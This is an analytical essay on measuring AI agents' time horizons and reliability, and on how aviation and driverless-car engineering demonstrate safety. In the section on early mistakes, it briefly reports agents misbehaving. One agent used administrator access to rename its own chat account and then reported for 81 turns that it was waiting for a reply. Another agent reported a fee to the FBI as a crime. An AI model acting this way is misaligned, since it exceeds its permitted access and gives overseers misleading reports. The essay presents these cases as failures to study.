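Kwa, Bloom and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, summarised the curve with a single number, the *time horizon*, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An agent's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. The best model they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that by November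 2026 the longest horizon of any public model had reached 27 hours, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons now double about every 3.6 months.

### Human hours and running hours

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. Each agent then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a *log-logistic* curve to the results:

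chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

A 27-hour horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can run. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and an agent can run for weeks on easy work without having a long horizon. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated program, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to somebody who remembers the earlier ones.

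The human times come from people new to the task, whom METR compares to a recent hire or a freelancer. An employee who already knows the project might finish a 27-hour task much faster.

A model with a 50% success rate can still succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would have helped only on the tasks with mixed results.

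### An agent's half-life

Few employers would accept work that is wrong half the time, so they need to know how much shorter a task must be for an agent to complete it reliably. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple answer in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (Forethought, 2025). He assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, where the task's length is the time a human would need to complete it. Under this constant hazard rate, the agent's 50% horizon is a half-life, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

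Ord suggested that a long task is a series of smaller tasks, and that an agent must succeed at all of them. Under this model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh, and the 99% horizon a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, while METR measured 15 minutes.

The human results didn't fit a constant hazard rate as well. People succeeded at about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant rate would give them a 6% chance at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord thought people might be better at correcting their mistakes, but also noted that combining the results of people with different abilities would produce the same pattern.

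In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. He found that the shape parameter k was below 1 for every model, which means the hazard rate falls as a task goes on. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted the correction in February, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, and put the typical value for agents at about 0.6.

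The table shows what each value of k implies for an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours. The horizon at a success rate p is 27 hours multiplied by (ln(1/p)/ln 2)^(1/k).

| Required success rate | Horizon if k = 1 | Horizon if k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 70 minutes |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 84 seconds |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 2 seconds |

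For a given 50% horizon, a falling hazard rate makes an agent more likely to fail on short tasks, because more of the failures come early, but more likely to succeed on long ones. On a task ten times as long as its horizon, an agent would succeed 0.1% of the time if k were 1, 6% if k were 0.6, and 20% if k were 0.37, the human value.

Hamilton found no clear link between a model's size and its k. Newer models have improved because their hazard rate is lower throughout a task, which lengthens the horizon by the same factor at every success rate. If horizons keep lengthening this way, doubling every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would reach one hour in about five months if k is 1 and in about 20 months if k is 0.6.

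### Why nobody knows the 99% horizon

Even the 50% horizon is uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March that seemed much too low to her. The 27-hour figure is close to her original forecast, although it comes from a different set of tasks.

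Much of the uncertainty comes from the tasks. The earlier set had about 230, ranging from one second to just over 20 hours, and few of them were long. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to about seven. The human times are noisy too. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that 80% of individual times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, or a factor of four where METR had to guess the length. The tasks that appear longest are probably the ones it has overestimated most, which would inflate the horizons of the best models. The November update added much longer tasks, so the newest models' horizons are no longer close to the length of the longest tasks, but long tasks are also the hardest to time.

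The shape of the curve can affect an agent's estimated horizon as much as the data does. Agents sometimes fail very easy tasks, and METR's formula can fit these failures only with a shallower curve, which raises the 50% horizon. Better results on easy tasks can therefore lower this headline figure. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled.

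At 99%, the choice of curve matters most. Hamilton compared the Weibull and log-logistic curves on 14 language models, and each fitted better for seven of them. But according to Ord, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon a twentieth as long as the log-logistic curve gives. At that ratio, switching to the log-logistic curve would raise the 84-second estimate to about 28 minutes. Keeping the Weibull curve but using 0.9 for k, the top of Hamilton's range, gives about 15 minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

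Calling any of these curves a hazard rate is also a problem, because METR records whether an agent completed each task, but the curves don't show when in a task it went wrong. Hamilton points out that task length and difficulty are practically the same thing in these data. The apparent fall in the hazard rate could therefore come from differences between tasks, even if no agent becomes less likely to fail as it works.

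For example, suppose an agent has a half-life of 100 hours on one kind of task and five hours on another, and gets equal numbers of each. On average, it fails 27% of five-hour tasks. But once it has worked on a task for 20 hours without failing, its chance of failing in the next five hours is only 6.5%, because the task is probably of the easier kind. The hazard rate appears to fall over time, even though it is constant for each kind of task. GPT-5 always succeeded at some tasks and always failed at others, which suggests that half-lives differ widely between tasks.

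### From test tasks to real work

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that a 50% success rate is a low bar, and that nobody has data showing whether the trend holds at 95% or 99%. METR expects it to, because horizons at 50% and 80% have grown at about the same rate. Marcus's objection could stand even if METR is right, because the 99% horizon could double every few months and still be too short for most unsupervised work.

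Test tasks may also be easier for agents than ordinary work of the same length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's coding agents completed its own research tasks without help.

| Human time for the task | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If those agents had a 27-hour horizon on this work, they would complete a six-hour task between 75% and 86% of the time, depending on k. The comparison is rough because OpenAI estimated both the times and the success rates, and its researchers may give agents different work as the agents improve. But these problems are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

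OpenAI's figures also partly support the idea that differences between tasks make the hazard rate appear to fall. If the hazard rate were constant, doubling the length of a task would reduce a 46% success rate to 21%, but the agents' rate fell only to 35%. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. The average success rate across such different jobs will fall slowly with length even if the rate on each job falls quickly.

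The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data like these that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate how long a real research task an agent can do. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts implied. The evidence for slower growth is weaker than the evidence for the overestimate, because it covers only four months, and success on OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks almost tripled over seven months.

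One likely reason is that a computer can mark METR's main tasks, while much real work depends on judgment. METR's November update included some tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, even though two of them led its general index of AI capabilities (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

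### Early mistakes and late failures

Ord models a task as a chain of subtasks and assumes that an agent seldom recovers from failing one. To test this assumption, researchers have to look at what agents do after a mistake.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Akshit Sinha and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on a deliberately repetitive task. Each model received a list of words with a number for each. On every turn, it had to look up some of the words and add their numbers to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, but the models became less accurate as the turns went by.

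To find out why, the researchers altered the record of a model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. The more errors the record contained, the more likely the model was to make another, an effect they called *self-conditioning*. A language model learns to continue a text the way it began, so a record full of mistakes may lead it to make more. Larger models still had this problem, but models that reasoned at length before each answer were largely free of it. Most leading agents now reason this way, so self-conditioning is probably a smaller problem than it was in 2025. Meyerson and colleagues avoided it in their million-step puzzle by giving every move to a new agent with no record of earlier mistakes.

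The paper's title refers to a simple calculation. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row, while one that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of completing 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which looks trivial in a test of single steps, lets the model complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. Conversely, if a mistake raises an agent's error rate from 0.1% to 1% per step, the agent will on average get only a tenth as far before its next mistake.

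Mistakes about the state of the world can do more damage than arithmetic errors. In Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson published in 2025, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business, ordering stock by email, setting prices and paying a daily fee of $2. The decisions are simple, but a run can exceed 20 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Wang and colleagues note that every model tested had some runs that derailed because it misread a delivery schedule, lost track of an order or repeated the same actions in a loop. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made more money on average than the person who tried the same job. In one run, however, it treated the business as closed and reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

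Those breakdowns did not tend to happen when the model's working memory filled up, so a longer memory alone would probably not have prevented them. Newer models have long since replaced the ones tested, but the runs are still useful examples of an agent acting sensibly on a false belief for a long time. For instance, if an agent wrongly believes stock has arrived, it is reasonable for it to send someone to fill the machine.

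Wang and colleagues found the same delay between a mistake and its effects in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median run went wrong 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible only after another two thirds of the run. Most original faults were wrong decisions or invented facts. A problem was flagged in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error, even though most runs contained evidence against it.

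One published run, which Wang and colleagues use as an example, shows how this can happen. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator and changed its own account's name to "Alex Turner". Then it sent the question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would not have changed the account's name back.

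If faults were rare and equally likely at every point, the median one would occur halfway through a run. A constant hazard rate could produce a median of 18% only if the agents failed at nearly all such tasks. The early median fits Hamilton's finding that hazard rates fall, but it is weak support because Wang and colleagues looked for the earliest fault that contributed to each failure, which favours early faults. They also examined only failed runs, and successful runs may contain just as many early mistakes that somebody corrected.

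Anthropic's Claude, the AI model that analysed the runs, rated its confidence as high in only 38 cases. The researchers compared its answers with human labels for 88 runs. In 37 of them, Claude placed the origin of the failure earlier than the step people had marked as decisive. It may have traced the problem further back, as instructed, or it may have mistaken harmless steps for the cause. A text search of 58 runs of one system, which didn't depend on Claude's judgment, found that in 26 of them a content filter had shut down the agent in charge, and the surrounding software had then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

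### Twelve measures of reliability

A success rate leaves out much of what a user needs to know, such as whether an agent that completed a task today will complete it again tomorrow. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes four further questions from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries, and turns them into twelve measures. The paper uses "reliability" to cover all four, which is broader than the engineering definition, the probability that a system will do its job for a stated time.

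| Dimension | Question | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Results, choice of actions, order of actions, use of time and money |
| Robustness | Does it still work when something changes? | Tool failures, changes in data format, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it will succeed? | Calibration, discrimination, and a score that combines them |
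| Safety | How much harm do its failures do? | How often it breaks rules, and how seriously |

*Outcome consistency* shows how such a measure differs from accuracy. If an agent succeeds at a task in a share p of its runs, its score for that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores (1.6 − 1)², or 0.36, and one that succeeds in three out of five scores only 0.04. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, but so does one that always fails, because the user knows what to expect from it.

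Two agents with the same success rate can therefore be very different to work with. One might always complete the same half of its tasks and always fail the rest, so its consistency score would be perfect and a manager could learn which tasks to give it. The other might have an even chance of completing any task on each run, so experience wouldn't help the manager choose. Its true consistency score would be zero, although with only five runs per task it would score 0.2 on average by chance.

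The same inconsistency explains why companies and users can have different impressions of an agent. If an agent has an 80% chance of success each time, it will almost certainly succeed at least once in five attempts, which is enough for a demonstration. But it has only a 33% chance of succeeding all five times, which is what a customer who relies on it every working day needs each week.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web searches and files, and 26 from τ-bench, in which an agent handles airline customers' requests. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, changed the format of data, and made tools fail 20% of the time.

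Consistency was low for every model. Agents usually chose similar kinds of action each time but took them in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because more capable models have more ways to approach a problem. Agents handled failing tools and changed formats well, but many did worse when the same instruction was worded differently. Older software usually shows the opposite pattern, with a database error causing much more disruption than a customer who writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". The latest models handled rewording modestly better.

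*Calibration* improved noticeably. An agent is well calibrated if it is right 80% of the time when it says it is 80% confident. But even a perfectly calibrated agent may not help its user find mistakes, for example if it gets 80% of tasks right and reports 80% confidence on every one. Finding mistakes requires *discrimination*, which means that the agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Discrimination generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than earlier ones.

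Recent models were also safer, breaking far fewer of the airline's rules. Most violations were of low or moderate severity, and the most common were wrong charges and refunds. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall score because a good average could hide a rare disaster.

### Does reliability follow from capability?

Rabanser and colleagues concluded that reliability had improved only slightly during two years of rapid progress in capability. The overall reliability score rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Their conclusion fits these results, but the way they measured reliability partly explains why the improvement was so small.

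The separate findings on consistency and discrimination are better evidence of a lag than the overall trend, because the overall score averages many measures. Most models already scored close to the maximum when tools failed or formats changed, so those parts of the score had little room to rise. Outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the total. If a model's outcome consistency rose from 0.6 to 0.8, its users would notice, but the overall score would rise by only about 0.02.

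The tests were also small. The airline test started with 50 tasks, but another team found errors in 24 of them, such as mistakes in the answer key. With 26 left, each task accounts for almost four percentage points of a model's success rate. Removing the faulty tasks made nearly every agent look more predictable, because a wrong answer key can make a confident, correct agent seem overconfident. Rabanser and colleagues also used only one set-up of tools and instructions for each benchmark, and acknowledge that others could give quite different results. The same model might be much more consistent in an agent that checked its work or took a vote among several attempts.

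OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released stronger models since. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a test of spreadsheet and document analysis correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the model would need a 91% success rate per attempt to get that result. But a perfectly consistent model, which always got the same questions right and the others wrong, would need only 62.5%. Without the average success rate, the figure can't show whether consistency has improved.

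A more basic objection is that enough capability will bring reliability with it. This must be true in the limit, because an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent. The formula also suggests why consistency might lag for a while. As a model's success rate on a task rises from 0 to 100%, its consistency score falls from 1 to 0 and then climbs back to 1. A model that used to fail a task every time and now succeeds in four runs out of five is more useful, but its consistency score has dropped from 1 to 0.36. On this view, low consistency shows that many of the test tasks are at the edge of what current models can do, and better models will succeed at them consistently.

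This is probably right for a fixed set of tasks, but users don't keep giving agents the same tasks. When agents became dependable at one-hour jobs, people started to give them jobs that take a day, and some of those are always at the limit of what the agents can do. Whether this does harm depends on the user. A company that needs the same invoices processed every month will benefit as models improve if it doesn't also give the agent harder work.

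The objection also has little bearing on discrimination, which is whether an agent is less confident about the jobs it will fail than about those it will complete. An agent with a 90% success rate will fail about ten of every 100 jobs. If it is reliably less confident about those ten, a person can check the doubtful ones and let the rest through. Otherwise, someone has to check all 100 or accept about ten unidentified mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues make the related point that coding assistants became popular despite imperfect reliability because programmers could review their work before it took effect. Reviewing a day-long task may take hours, and the mistake that matters could be near the beginning.

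## Can anyone show in advance that a system will be reliable enough?

An AI agent that fails one task in ten can still be useful if somebody checks its work, but a mistake by an aircraft's flight controls may cause a crash before anyone notices it. The aircraft's makers therefore have to show, before it carries passengers, that such a failure is extremely unlikely. Their most direct evidence is a long test without a failure.

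### The rule of three

If a system fails each trial independently with probability p, its chance of passing n trials in a row is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, a system with p = 3/n would have about a 5% chance of passing all n trials, and a less reliable system would have a smaller chance. After n trials without a failure, statisticians therefore put the 95% upper bound on p at about 3/n, which is called the *rule of three*. For example, 3,000 trials without a failure support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the system fails less than once in 1,000 trials.

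The rule also applies to hours of operation. To support aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, engineers would have to run a system for three billion hours without a failure. That would take about 340,000 years with one unit, or about 340 years with 1,000 units running at once. One failure during the test would raise the requirement to 4.7 billion hours.

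The target is not excessive. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years. Each aircraft is also likely to have many other critical systems.

### Shortcuts that fall short

Engineers can predict the reliability of simple hardware from tests on its parts. Software fails because of design faults, which are much harder to predict. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examined several ways to avoid the enormous tests needed to measure very low failure rates directly, and concluded that none could establish rates as low as aviation needs.

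One method uses *reliability-growth models*, which predict how reliable a program will become from the times between failures as programmers find and fix faults. Littlewood and Strigini consider such models accurate in many cases, but only for modest targets. In one command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units after 40 failures and 1,054 after 130. That estimate rose less than fourfold while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

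Butler and Finelli applied a reliability growth model, which predicts future failure rates from the effect of past repairs, to a program that failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and 0.08% after its sixth. Their target was one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach it, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years on average. Most growth models also leave out the chance that a repair introduces a new fault.

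Another method is to run several separately written versions of a program and multiply their failure rates. If each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in ten billion hours. But if two actually fail together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would probably show no joint failures. Engineers who took this as proof of independence would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of more than 300. Knight and Leveson could detect shared failures among the student programs they tested only because those failures were fairly common.

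Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who has no prior opinion of a program and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing. Under their assumptions, the observer should give it a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running for another t hours without failing, which is a continuous version of Laplace's rule. After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only one chance in a million of lasting another billion. The observer needs other evidence to justify more confidence than this.

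A good record with earlier programs adds little evidence that the next one will be reliable enough. If a development method has produced ten sufficiently reliable programs in ten attempts, the chance that the next will fall short is still 1 in 12 by Laplace's rule. A mathematical proof can provide much stronger evidence, but Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that the proof may contain a mistake and that the formal description it applies to may not match the real world. Computer proof checkers have since made mistakes in proofs much less of a problem, but the description can still be wrong. The Mars Polar Lander's software, for example, met its requirements, but those requirements did not account for a false landing signal.

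*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. If so, developers who merely follow a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk. This is compatible with the earlier papers, whose objections concern extremely low failure rates. A less extreme claim, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, needs about 30,000 tests without a failure, which is often possible. British nuclear guidelines from the early 1990s treated that rate as the best anyone could assume for safety-critical software, so a plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms.

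### How aviation certifies software anyway

Aviation authorities certified software without solving this problem. According to the guidance for airliner software that Littlewood and Strigini quote, no available method could estimate the probability of remaining errors with enough confidence. The guidance therefore sets no numerical limit on that probability and instead specifies which practices developers should follow and what they should document. The British authority certified the Airbus A320, which depended on digital flight controls, on this basis. *Design for validation* quotes Brian Perry, a senior official at the authority, as admitting that it could not fully verify the software.

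*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the usual process for checking that a new aircraft system is safe. Engineers define the aircraft and its surroundings, state what the new system must do, and look for ways it could cause harm. They write safety requirements and check that these deal with every hazard they have found. If a requirement adds equipment, such as a fire extinguisher in the electronics bay, they must also consider how that equipment could fail. Finally, they check the design and the code, mainly through reviews, automatic analysis and testing. The more dangerous a function is, the more independent the checkers must be from the developers.

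The American aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but not software alone, because the harm a program can do depends on what it controls. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident involving a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to check that software met its safety requirements. They trace the failures to the requirements themselves, as with MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX. This record suggests that careful checking works much better than anyone can prove in advance. It doesn't show which practices are responsible, and it is less reassuring about software whose requirements nobody can write down completely.

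Simplicity and gradual change probably explain part of the record. If a new aircraft keeps most of a proven design, engineers can concentrate on the differences, and the old design's years in service are some evidence that the new one will be reliable. But even 10,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would take a century to reach three billion hours. Good service can also end suddenly. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

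### How many miles are enough?

Driverless cars pose the same difficulty because road deaths are rare. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, uses the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

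If deaths do occur, the company must drive far more miles. Estimating a rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, which means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so four million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before public release.

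Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It covered most of that distance while carrying paying passengers or travelling between them, so the public service accumulated mileage that a test fleet could not. The table compares Waymo's crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts are calculated from the company's published differences and percentages.

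| Crash outcome | Human drivers, expected | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, and includes injuries to people outside its cars. Its figures for human drivers come from police reports and mileage in the same counties. The company adjusts them because its cars spend more time in some neighbourhoods than others, and because drivers don't report about a third of injury crashes. It doesn't adjust for unreported crashes when it compares serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

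Three serious crashes is a small number, but chance is very unlikely to explain a gap this large. If the expected figure of 58 is exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Crashes serious enough for a person to report to police were 68% less common overall, though only 35% less common in San Francisco and 4% more common in Austin, where the sample was small.

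Critics object that the average for human drivers includes people who are distracted or driving old cars. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports their view that the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which found 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for recent car models. Newer vehicles therefore seem to explain little of the difference. Comparing Waymo with sober, attentive drivers is harder, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

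The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over Waymo's distance, so even a record of no deaths would barely show an improvement. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self driving cars* gives a stricter comparison from Philip Koopman, who estimates that unimpaired drivers go perhaps 200 million miles between deaths. Showing with 95% confidence that a system matches that rate would take about 600 million miles without a death.

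### One fleet is not thousands of drivers

These calculations treat crashes as separate events. This is reasonable when one car misjudges a turn, but a faulty update or an earthquake could affect thousands of cars at once. For such failures, years of operation matter more than miles driven. IIHS dates Waymo's public driverless service to 2020. Even six years without a fleet-wide disaster would show, with 95% confidence, only that such disasters happen no more than once every two years on average, however many cars had been on the road.

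The average does show how bad such a disaster would have to be to cancel the benefit so far. Waymo's cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, so a day with 100 extra crashes would leave most of the gain, though a much larger fleet could have a much worse day. Waymo's comparison also leaves out harm that involves no collision, such as when a car delays an ambulance or passes a stopped school bus. It excludes freeways too, where the company's cars drove into construction zones. Infobae reports Koopman's argument that safety dashboards can serve as public relations by playing down unusual cases and traffic jams.

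Outside researchers cannot monitor these risks continuously. Companies have to report crashes to the federal government, but not the miles they drive, so IIHS could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily. The researchers also had to read crash descriptions to decide which incidents a human driver would have reported. Their study, *Rise of the machines*, calls this method unsustainable as fleets grow.

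### When evidence goes out of date

Waymo's total combines miles driven by many versions of its software, because each version alone has driven too few for a useful comparison. The total shows whether the service has been safer than human driving. It is weaker evidence about next month's software, because an update can introduce new faults, as the August 2025 release did when it made cars pass stopped school buses.

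Suppose a company drives one version of its software for 50 million miles. At the human rate in Waymo's comparison, it would have about 11 serious crashes, so a large improvement or decline would probably show. The expected number of deaths would be only about 0.5. By the time the company had enough evidence about deaths, it would probably have replaced the software several times.

AI agents have more parts that can change. Pan and colleagues call for retesting after every change and suggest that a written reliability argument should list the events that require retesting. Engineers can save a great deal of work by retesting only the parts that a change affects, but with a language model it is often hard to know which parts those are.

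*Accelerated testing* can provide evidence faster if the system normally makes few decisions. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that normally takes one input a day and fails at their target rate would, if tested at ten inputs a second, first fail after 1.3 years on average. A flight controller already handles ten or more inputs a second, so the same test would take over a million years. The tester also needs a quick way to check each answer. For AI, Pan and colleagues include tests with corrupted data, hostile inputs and harsher environments in accelerated testing, but engineers can infer little about the failure rate in normal use from the rate under such stress unless they know how the two rates are related.

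*Fault injection* means deliberately causing a fault to see how the system responds, as Rabanser and colleagues did when they made agents' tools fail. Suppose a sensor fails once in 10,000 hours, and a safeguard is meant to catch every failure. If engineers inject 3,000 sensor failures and the safeguard catches them all, the rule of three puts its chance of missing one below 1 in 1,000. A sensor failure that the safeguard misses would then happen less than once in ten million hours. Showing this by waiting for failures to occur on their own would take 30 million hours of operation.

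The calculation depends on the assumption that the injected failures resemble real ones. If 1% of real sensor failures are of a kind nobody thought to inject, and the safeguard misses them all, the upper bound on dangerous failures is eleven times higher. Littlewood and Strigini recommend estimating the chance that each such assumption is wrong and, to be cautious, treating the system as certain to fail if it is wrong.

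Reliability-growth models can use the results of all these tests. Pan and colleagues, who count retraining as a repair, suggest including the trained model's version and changes to its documents in the calculation. Engineers can use a reliability-growth model to check whether repairs are reducing failures that happen every week, but it cannot make up for the lack of data on a failure that has never happened.

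### Claims, arguments and doubts

A *safety case* combines the different kinds of evidence into a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Waymo uses one to decide whether to release its software, and several AI companies have begun to adopt them. The main claim might be that a car is safe to operate in a certain city. The argument divides this claim into smaller ones, each of which needs evidence or a further argument.

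MCAS shows why the argument matters as well as the evidence. A safety case could have cited Boeing's simulator tests as evidence that pilots would correct an unwanted command. But those tests left out the other warnings that a faulty sensor sets off. A reviewer could have recorded this as a doubt and refused to accept the claim until Boeing repeated the tests with those warnings.

The Royal Air Force's Nimrod shows how a safety case can fail. In September 2006, one of these patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) concluded that preparing the safety case had been the best chance to identify the danger, fuel escaping near a very hot pipe, and that the people responsible missed it. They had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway, and treated the safety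 case as paperwork. About 40% of the hazards listed in it were still unresolved.

Nancy Leveson cited the Nimrod in a 2011 criticism of safety cases. People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't, which psychologists call *confirmation bias*. Leveson argued that analysts should try to show that the system is unsafe, and start while designers can still change it. A safety case written after the design is finished comes too late to influence it, and the people writing it have a strong incentive to conclude that the system is safe.

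Bloomfield and Rushby agree about the danger and name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards in this kind of work. Their method, Assurance 2.0, requires authors to record *defeaters*, which are specific doubts about any claim, piece of evidence or step in the argument. Authors must refute each doubt or accept it openly as a remaining risk. They keep the refuted doubts in the file so that later reviewers can check the answers. Critics can also write a counter-case to argue that the system is unsafe.

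Reviewers using the method also estimate how much each piece of evidence should change their confidence that a system is safe. Suppose a reviewer thinks a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If a safe system would pass a test 99% of the time and an unsafe one 90%, a pass raises the reviewer's confidence that the system is safe only from 50% to 52%. If an unsafe system would pass only 10% of the time, a pass raises it to 91%. Many easy tests can therefore provide weaker evidence of safety than one test that an unsafe system would probably fail.

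These rules answer much of Leveson's criticism in principle. Whether they work in practice probably depends on who raises the doubts and who decides an answer is good enough. A company that wants to release a product can record only weak doubts and refute them all. An independent reviewer with access to the system and the power to delay its release would make this harder, but could still miss a hazard that nobody has imagined.

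Bloomfield and Rushby want a safety case to include both an estimate of how safe the system is and how confident its writers are in that estimate. The confidence can matter more than the estimate. Suppose the estimate is one failure in a billion hours and the writers are 95% confident, so they expect to be wrong one time in twenty. If the true rate when they are wrong is one failure in 100,000 hours, the average risk is about 500 times the estimate. Making the estimated rate ten times lower would hardly change that average, but halving the chance of being wrong would roughly halve it.

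## Which methods of safety-critical engineering carry over to advanced AI?

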